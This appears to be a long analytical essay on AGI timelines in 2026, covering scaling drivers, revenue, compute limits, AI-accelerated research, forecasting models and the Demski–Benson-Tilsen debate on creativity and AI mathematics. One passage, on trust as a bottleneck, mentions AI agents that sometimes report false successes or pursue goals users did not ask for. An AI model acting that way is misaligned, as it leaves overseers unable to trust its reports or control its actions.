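AI has kept improving despite years of predictions that it was about to stall. Todd's four drivers help explain this. When one yields less than expected, the others can keep progress going.

**Pretraining** still improves models when companies can afford to make them much larger. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was reportedly about five times the size of the company's previous best model. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, it brought six months' worth of progress in three months. Wiblin noted in July that the pace had then returned to normal for two months, as one would expect if the jump came from size alone. He expects another jump each time a company trains a new largest model from scratch, perhaps every year or two. METR's November estimate of a doubled pace suggests that more than a single jump was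 involved.

Pretraining may also explain how much models can now do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, a level the same researchers had expected around the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 tests, and those 10 were evidently too easy to show its limit. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

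**Reinforcement learning** has mostly made models more reliable over many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, while 99.9% accuracy raises that to about 90%. In this simple picture, halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time, so horizons grow exponentially if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. Wiblin gives roughly this explanation for why Claude Opus 4.5 suddenly became useful in late 2025. Errors had become rare enough that handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself. As far as he can tell, nobody had solved any of the supposed obstacles, such as getting models to keep learning on the job.

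But some of the recent speed may be temporary. Reinforcement learning at first used only a small part of developers' computing power, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing budget. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as that budget. This is a good reason to take the seven-month line in the table seriously, although METR's latest figure shows no return to that pace.

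**Longer thinking** looks more sustainable than it did in 2025, when it seemed the weakest of the four. The concern was that if most of the improvement came from it, AI would eventually cost more than the people it replaced. Redwood Research has since found that successful AI runs on METR's tasks cost about 3% of what human labour would, and that this share has stayed about the same as the tasks have become longer. Models write far more reasoning than they used to, but mostly because they are doing bigger jobs, which would also take a person longer.

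This was only one analysis of one set of tasks, but it persuaded Wiblin to withdraw much of his earlier concern. It also means that a company could let a model think for roughly 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. This would be a one-time gain, and probably a modest one, because extra thinking helps less and less. A company might still pay for it if the alternative were an AI researcher with a very high salary.

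**Agent software** turns these gains into finished work. In December 2025, programmers reported leaving Anthropic's Claude Code alone for 10 or 20 hours to build whole applications from one short request. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model that can direct other AI agents, check their work and keep track of a single job over billions of words and word fragments, for less than $6 an hour. Better agent software can also speed up an existing model. When OpenAI released Astra, changes to its agent software and the model's greater efficiency together let users finish web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

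### What customers pay

Customer spending is a useful check on these measurements, because customers have no reason to care how a model scores on a test. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion. Claude Code alone had reached $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. In July Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026.

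The companies are achieving this growth while charging more than it costs to run their models. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May, which means it charges over three times that cost. This leaves out the enormous cost of research and training. Customers are also competing for old hardware. The rent for an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by half in the months after coding agents became popular, even though the cost of computing had been falling by about 30% a year for a decade.

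Lifland and colleagues now use revenue as one way to forecast the automated coder, alongside time horizons and how much AI speeds up programmers. Revenue is useful because developers can't easily train a model to score well on it. But it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses change their habits, and much of the recent growth came from programmers, whose work already suits AI best. Still, revenue shows that AI is valuable for at least some real jobs, which was in doubt a few years ago.

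Revenue growth also shows why extending trends is risky. Over five and a half months in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to multiply by 85 in a year. At that rate, it would equal the world's entire economic output in early 2028. Unless AI transforms the economy first, the growth has to slow a great deal before then.

### Why the next few years matter most

The same is true, more slowly, of the resources that go into AI. The largest technology companies are spending about $600 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. If that doubled every year, it would reach nearly $10 trillion in 2030, or around a twelfth of the world's current annual output. Wiblin estimates that the industry would need about $600 billion a year in revenue to earn a good return on this year's spending alone. That looks possible if sales keep growing for another couple of years, but it is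 hard to see how investors could keep doubling their spending for another ten.

Chips will probably set a limit around the same time. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI computing power has still tripled each year because the chips are getting better and AI companies are taking a growing share of them from makers of phones, computers and games consoles. By 2030 AI companies will be taking a huge fraction of all the chips and memory produced, and after that they can't take much more from other buyers. Electricity may be a problem too, since power stations and grid connections take years to build.

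Suppose, for illustration, that better chips raise the computing power of each machine's output by 40% a year. Once AI companies could no longer increase their share, their computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year (1.2 × 1.4). A tenfold increase, which takes about two years at the present rate, would take more than four. Progress in software would probably slow too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

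This is a reason to expect a higher hazard rate over the next few years than afterwards. Nobody knows how much more computing power AGI requires, but suppose each doubling has a 5% chance of bringing it, if it hasn't arrived already. If computing power triples every year, it doubles about 1.6 times a year, which gives a hazard rate of nearly 8% a year. If growth slows to a factor of 1.7 a year, that means about 0.75 doublings, and the rate falls to just under 4%. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder, the hazard rate also fell after 2032.

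The year of the slowdown is uncertain. Investors could lose confidence in 2027, or revenue could grow fast enough to pay for new chip factories and delay it by several years. AI could also start to improve itself quickly enough that computing power matters less. But if growth in computing power has slowed by the early 2030s and AGI hasn't arrived, forecasters who relied on these trends should move their predicted dates later by more than the number of years that have passed.

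## Could AI speed up its own development?

Computing power will probably grow more slowly after about 2030, but AI progress could stay fast if AI took over the research that improves AI. Each model would then help its makers build the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and the forecasts with the earliest dates for AGI depend on it. AI already does much of the coding at leading companies, so the loop has started in a weak form. People disagree about how much this has sped up AI research and whether the speedup will keep growing.

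### How the loop would work

To improve a model, a researcher thinks of a change, codes it, tests it on a small scale, interprets the result and decides what to try next. The best changes go into the next big training run. Suppose one round takes ten working days: four for coding, four for running and analysing the experiment, and two for choosing the next one.

If AI makes the coding four times as fast, a round takes seven days. A later model can also start the experiments, notice when they crash, fix the fault and analyse the results. If that halves the four days spent on experiments, a round takes five. Eventually an AI might also choose the research directions by deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Halving the time this takes brings the round down to four days, and fewer rounds would be wasted if the AI chose better. The company could then test two and a half times as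 many ideas in the same period. Its next model would arrive sooner and be better at all three kinds of work.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that this loop takes the scenario from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. But the loop can't run continuously, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better training methods. When Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model in August 2026, their estimated probability of very fast progress fell.

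So far AI has mostly helped with the coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents by type of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were doing more of every type of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output.

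### Forecasting the automated coder

Lifland and colleagues have a simple way to forecast the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. They start from coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's programming goes because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they look at the uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is *u* now and must reach *U*, and the doubling time is *d*, then the wait is

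*d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. The other rows in the table change one input at a time.

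| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The date depends surprisingly little on the uplift needed, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Present uplift matters more, but even 1.04, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers credible, only moves the date to spring 2030. An error in the doubling time is more serious because it changes the length of the whole wait proportionally.

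The doubling time is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate starts from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 over seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the true figure was longer.

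Small errors in the first survey would change this calculation a lot, and nobody can judge their own productivity precisely enough to avoid them. The uncorrected doubling time would be 1.4 months if the uplift at that time was really 1.1, and 2.7 months if it was 1.5.

The full AI Futures Model uses "effective compute", which combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in methods. For example, a company that doubles its computing power and adopts methods that need half as much for the same result increases its effective compute fourfold. The model includes trends in staff and computing power, and AI's help with research feeds back into the growth of effective compute. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, so the uplift minus one doubles faster as the automated coder gets closer. The model also calculates how much uplift the automated coder needs,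 with a median of 32. Kokotajlo uses 20 in the simple version because the full model leaves out the possibility that AIs will do coding tasks less efficiently than people.

When Kokotajlo ran the full model on time horizons or revenue instead, he got nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the three methods share the rest of the model and he guessed many of the inputs. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

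An automated coder would not be AGI. It might still need people to choose which experiments to run, and it could be a poor lawyer or manager. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher next, then TED-AI. Halstead has lengthened some of the model's estimates of how long this will take and shortened others. In a quarter of the simulations, the step from automated coder to TED-AI takes at least six months, to allow for delays that the mathematics leaves out. Other simulations have an upper limit of two, five or ten years, because AI would probably also speed up chip design and production.

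Since November, Lifland and colleagues have expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so they must expect the automated coder by then too. Kokotajlo's August inputs imply progress too slow for that. If the uplift was already 4 in August and the uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's surveys would imply, the simple formula gives May 2027.

### How much faster do people work?

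The best-designed study of AI's effect on programmers gave the least encouraging result. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Instead, they took 19% longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

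AI has improved a lot since then. A later METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Neither study covered programmers at leading AI companies, who have better models and spend far more on using them. But the earlier study is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

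Most of the evidence for large productivity gains from AI comes from people's estimates of their own output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

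According to the table above, if staff believe the uplift is 4 and it is really 2, the automated coder arrives eight months later than their figure implies. That delay is modest as long as the doubling time is right. It would be worse if the exaggeration grew from survey to survey, as it might when colleagues are excited about a new model, because the uplift would then appear to double faster than it does.

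Other measures don't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, but each has weaknesses. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily more useful.

Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the same code, which trains a small AI, run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean companies could train real models 52 times as fast. But the comparison with a person is fair, and it suggests that AI is already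 superhuman at improving code when someone else has set a clear goal.

OpenAI has published more about where its agents fail. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November figures, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, make the intern sound as if it needs a lot of supervision:

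| Work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours for a person, March | 23% |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, October | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, March | 13% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs, August–October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models, August–October | 25% |

The success rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, so the agents' abilities may have grown faster or slower than the success rates did. In the first half of the year, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, though an agent that needs help can still save time.

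Researchers at OpenAI are certainly using agents more. In mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Between then and October, the median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 to $2,400. Emberson finds the same pace in the wider data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These figures measure what goes into the research, and they could keep doubling for a while even if the extra work were nearly worthless.

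A hypothetical question in the November report gives a better guide to what the agents are worth. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. If the alternative was having no agents, a team of 60 people with them is worth about as much as a team of 100 without, so the agents multiply the value of research staff by about 1.7. Greenblatt had privately estimated the same effect of AI on research labour earlier in the year. Both estimates are subjective, but they cover research as a whole, which may be why they are so much lower than Anthropic's fourfold gain.

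### Has progress itself sped up?

People could be working much faster without the models improving any faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main attempt to measure the models' improvement directly. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. They used Anthropic's own capabilities index, which relies mostly on tests with clear goals and checkable answers. The company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

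METR considered whether computing power for training, hiring, data or better methods could explain this speed-up. It concluded that changes in the growth of computing power could not. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of it. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

The public numbers are compatible with a much smaller effect. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, with the same 80% share, AI would speed up progress by only 8%. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR's staff were more worried after seeing that evidence. They hadn't expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to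 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it might be about to meet this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

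Forecasters used to consider a larger acceleration unlikely. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold speed-up. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' barely changed. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027, so growth would have to average three times its earlier pace starting almost now.

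Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Critics give several reasons to think it won't compound like that.

### Coding is only part of the work

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts soon take most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share *f* of the work and AI makes it *u* times as fast, the whole job goes

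1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*u*)

times as fast. Suppose coding is half of AI research. Twentyfold uplift would then make research 1.9 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double its speed. Both companies have noticed the effect. Anthropic's staff now produce code faster than people can review it, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time.

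People who expect fast progress reply that AI will speed up the rest of the work too. If it also made the other half three times as fast, research would go about five times as fast overall. Anthropic estimates that its existing automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

AI also makes it practical to do work that would otherwise take too long. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand, a job that the engineer in charge thought would take a person four years. Such examples impress people more than they should, because a job that nobody thought was worth four years of an engineer's time can't have been worth four years of progress.

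### Experiments need chips

Even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would have to share their company's computers, which would limit how fast they could make progress. Linch (2026) therefore argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up research work by far more than two times.

OpenAI's survey allows a rough estimate of how much computing power matters. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep its agents, which suggests that either loss would slow research by about the same amount. Economists often assume that output is proportional to labour<sup>*a*</sup> × capital<sup>1−*a*</sup>. If computing power stands in for capital, the survey implies that *a* is about 0.41. With the same computing power, a 20-fold increase in research labour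 would then make research only 3.4 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take more than five times the labour.

This estimate uses answers to a hypothetical question at one company, and the formula may be too optimistic. It assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips, but some experiments have to be large. If agents multiply research labour by 1.7, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.2, while METR's figures imply that AI gives Anthropic a speed-up of 1.7. Either Anthropic gets much more from AI than OpenAI's researchers do, or one of the estimates is wrong.

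The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer chips. They write faster code, catch bugs before they ruin an expensive run and choose more informative experiments. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers at a company are about four times as good at choosing experiments as the median researcher. Giving every team an AI with that skill would be like giving them several times as many chips for experiments. An AI with better judgement than any human might help even more.

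Anthropic has tried something like this on a small scale. It asked AI agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and scored each method on a scale from the weak model's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. If that is common, researchers will need large experiments to learn which small-scale successes carry over, and AI will save less computing power than its advocates hope.

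Chips are valuable enough that companies quickly find other uses for them. In August, new security rules led OpenAI's researchers to use 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning with Astra models within a week. They made up for about 85% of that drop by using other models.

### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so later ones tend to take more work. The loop speeds up only if AI makes research faster by a larger factor than the work grows. Suppose each step of progress takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each step makes research 1.3 times as fast, every step takes about 15% longer than the last, and the loop slows down. If each step makes research twice as fast, every step takes three quarters as long as the last. A first step of 12 months would then be followed by one of nine months and one of just under seven.

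No one knows the real numbers. METR reported no sign at Anthropic of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. A year of faster progress also can't settle whether the acceleration will continue, because the race could change as the easy uses of AI run out. Lifland thinks a shortage of good training data would probably delay the automated coder a little, at least if AI-generated data can't fully replace human data.

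### Who chooses the research?

Benson-Tilsen's more basic objection is that coding isn't what holds back the most important research. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, an automated coder would mostly help people test the wrong ideas faster.

Anthropic answers that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is now very good at this kind of work. Even if AI never learns to choose research directions well, each person can direct far more work than before. This convincingly explains how companies improve their existing models, but it answers Benson-Tilsen only if the same process can lead to AGI. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's methods can produce the judgement AI still lacks.

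There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the answer from Mythos Preview in 64%.

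These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the test overstates the models' ability. In 127 other cases where the researcher's decision was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The gain from 51% to 64% is encouraging, but a company that let these models run its research would probably get worse decisions than it does now. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

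Halstead raises a related possibility, that trust will become the bottleneck. People need to check the work of an AI that is highly capable technically but sometimes reports false successes or pursues something its users didn't ask for. If its reliability improves more slowly than its technical skill, checking will take up a growing share of the time the AI saves, and growth in coding uplift will slow.

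## Do current systems lack something that general intelligence needs?

If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, more chips and faster experiments may not bring it soon. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defended this view in a written debate with Abram Demski in 2025. Demski began by giving about a 50% chance of self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and lowered that to about 30% by the end. Results from 2026 can support either side. AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics that year, but it still fell short of professional standards in fairly ordinary research work.

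### The case that models mostly copy

Benson-Tilsen presumes that general intelligence probably depends on several ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found few of them. A computer program won't contain them by accident, just as a pile of steel won't happen to be a bridge. Benson-Tilsen therefore argues that unless there is good evidence that researchers already have the ideas, forecasters should spread their probability for AGI's arrival over many decades.

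Benson-Tilsen attributes models' rising test scores to absorbed human knowledge, which would make the scores weaker evidence of general intelligence than they seem. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out something unfamiliar. Over centuries, people used their fluid intelligence to build up a vast store of knowledge, and they wrote much of it down. Pretraining gave models a large part of that store within a few years. Their scores rose sharply, but they might have been unable to produce any of that knowledge themselves.

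Benson-Tilsen says that forecasters who extend the trend are like someone who sees carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicts a carriage that can tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but only because people invented other ways to power them.

The two men agreed about what models in 2025 did badly. Models needed far more data than people to learn the same thing. Demski found that they explained category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a good textbook does, but made basic mistakes when a question departed from the usual examples. A person who knew as much as a model would surely notice many connections between fields that the models missed.

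Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, explains why such failures are easy to overlook. A student who talks fluently about category theory can almost always recognise its structures in a new setting, because people rarely learn to talk that way without understanding. The same inference doesn't hold for a language model. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks that an impressive performance should raise people's opinion of the machine and also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task needed. This is reasonable advice, but someone who applied it after every success could avoid ever counting a success as evidence of general intelligence.

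### How Demski answers

Demski first replied that developers keep finding ways past the limits of their methods, as they did by adding reinforcement learning to pretraining. Later methods might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, his term for everything that follows from combining what people already know. Models might also infer new general rules from known examples. In one experiment, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because the model already had the concepts it needed and only had to attach them to a new name.

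Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live version of the debate, argued that even if Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, Demski should expect others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that this is a serious problem for AI safety, where the first unnoticed failure might be fatal, whereas researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail, learn from it and try again.

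Demski had given odds for 2030, but Bagiński answered that unlimited retries guarantee only eventual success. This objection seems right, because getting a date from Demski's argument would require knowing roughly how many failures lie ahead and how long each will take to fix.

Demski's other reply was that AI doesn't need to be very creative to speed up AI research. Researchers have published thousands of ideas that nobody has properly combined or tested. A professor might have a plan for an AI system that would take graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could write the code in a few weeks, people could try all the neglected ideas and quickly learn which ones work.

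Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would help, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He thought the missing ideas were of a kind that even a lucky researcher has only once, and most never have. He put the chance that the leading companies' current line of work would produce AGI by 2030 at under 4%.

Demski started with an estimate of 50% but lowered it when he tried to describe the next few years step by step. By his count, companies had made a major change to their training methods about once every two years, with chat training in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. That left time for only one or two more changes before AI would have to be a capable researcher. Otherwise, larger training runs alone would have to be enough before the money for them ran out around 2028. He thought both were possible, but less likely than his first estimate implied.

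### The premise each finds in the other

Benson-Tilsen complained that people who expect AGI soon leave out a step. They see AI doing more and more tasks and conclude that it will soon do truly creative work. This follows only if AI's creativity has been growing along with the number of tasks it can do, or if uncreative AI can help people invent creative AI within a few years. Benson-Tilsen asked Demski to choose one of these claims and defend it. Demski relied on both, but conceded that the second may partly depend on the first, since models with no creativity at all could hardly start a wave of AI-made inventions.

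Demski thought that Benson-Tilsen was also assuming something, that the missing ideas are rare and deep. Progress in some fields doesn't depend on such ideas. In Demski's experience, a programmer can often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster through a series of small improvements, and AI researchers can test their ideas quickly. Demski therefore questioned why AGI should have to wait for a once-in-a-generation genius. In reply, Benson-Tilsen mostly cited the history of ideas and the great complexity of minds. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but we can't use them to work out whether the delay will be five years or fifty.

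Demski also worried that "creativity" would come to mean whatever AI could not yet do. Benson-Tilsen has some protection against this charge, because he had written down three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as the ones people invent;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

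### What AI has since done in mathematics

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to use AI to answer ten research questions unlikely to have appeared in any training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Far more famous problems followed, including the unit-distance problem, which is simple enough to show what kind of thinking its solution needed.

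In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. But some other distances occur more often. A step of 1 across and 8 up and a step of 4 across and 7 up both cover a distance of √65, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Counting every direction, a point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8*n* pairs.

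Larger grids have room for distances that occur in even more ways. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows roughly as

*n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup>

where *c* is a constant. The exponent is always above 1 but sinks towards it as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. In the model's arrangements there are at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero, as OpenAI reported in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

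On a rough calculation, the new formula, with its exponent of 1.014, overtakes Erdős's grid only when *n* has about 10<sup>21</sup> digits, which is far more points than a person could draw. A computer could never have found this by moving points around and counting pairs. The model had to reason about the structure of the problem. It replaced the grid with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, a subject mathematicians had developed for other purposes.

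The result therefore applied existing techniques in a new way. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* groups it with other cases where AI applied known techniques that the experts either didn't know or hadn't thought of using. The model may also have benefited from trying the unpopular direction. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* notes that most mathematicians expected the grid to be close to the best possible, and that some people think Erdős's authority discouraged them from looking for anything better.

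AI's other big success that summer was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one can reverse a transformation built from polynomials. The counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a huge number of possibilities. The AI seems to have found it by combining a trained sense of where to look with a lot of computation.

Both results count against the view of AI that Demski and Benson-Tilsen shared in 2025. The models couldn't have copied the answers, because nobody had them, and in the unit-distance case most experts believed the opposite. Much respected human mathematics also consists of using a tool from one field in another. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in early 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. By May, he called the unit-distance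 proof the first result by an AI working alone that he found exciting in itself, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a greater achievement but harder to interpret. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

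So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why. The 17 million lines may contain a powerful new concept that people will use for the next century, or they may be an immense combination of familiar steps that no human would have had the patience to assemble. Until someone understands the proof, mathematicians can't use it to settle whether AI invents concepts. A skilled mathematician and an AI also produced it together, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit-distance proof is.

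### Do proofs count as new ideas?

Benson-Tilsen had already explained in the comments on the debate why results like these would not sway him much. One reader asked about AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system in which a language model suggests changes to code, a program scores each version, and the model then works from the best ones. It found ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps and cut the time to train Google's Gemini models by 1%. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of its improvements had come from something other than working through a lot of algebra, and the reader didn't think any had.

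The same reader later asked him whether he had changed his mind, now that AI had solved some of the easier problems Erdős left behind. He replied that he had changed it very little, because proving something nobody has proved is different from thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from models' reasoning and building further theory on them.

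The distinction is real. Any proof follows from axioms that people already accept, so in principle every theorem lies within Demski's deductive closure of human knowledge. When another reader pointed this out, Demski agreed that he should have limited the idea to what is reachable with a realistic amount of computing. But this also weakens the criticism that AI "only" combines known ideas, since for 167 years nobody had managed to combine them into a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

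The answer also depends on the standard one sets. Few people ever contribute a new concept to mathematics, and one commenter on the debate estimated that society might have to raise a billion people to get one who noticeably advances a particular field. Benson-Tilsen objects that every child forms ideas such as "chair" largely without help, and that an adult genius uses much the same ability. If he is right, AI could beat all living mathematicians at proving theorems and still lack something that a toddler has. AI may well lack this ability, but the more it achieves without it, the less obvious it is that AI needs the ability to transform the world.

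His first prediction still holds, as far as anyone can judge from proofs alone. His second looks doubtful, since it is hard to deny that the unit-distance proof was insightful. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he makes much the same case, but he now says that copying explains "the bulk" of what models can do, and accepts that reinforcement learning, better agent software and computers' natural advantages explain some of the rest.

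That claim is weaker than it may appear. The work that would bring AGI closer doesn't have to resemble most of what models do, and developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning. The Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, so Claude can't simply have been reproducing large amounts of human Lean.

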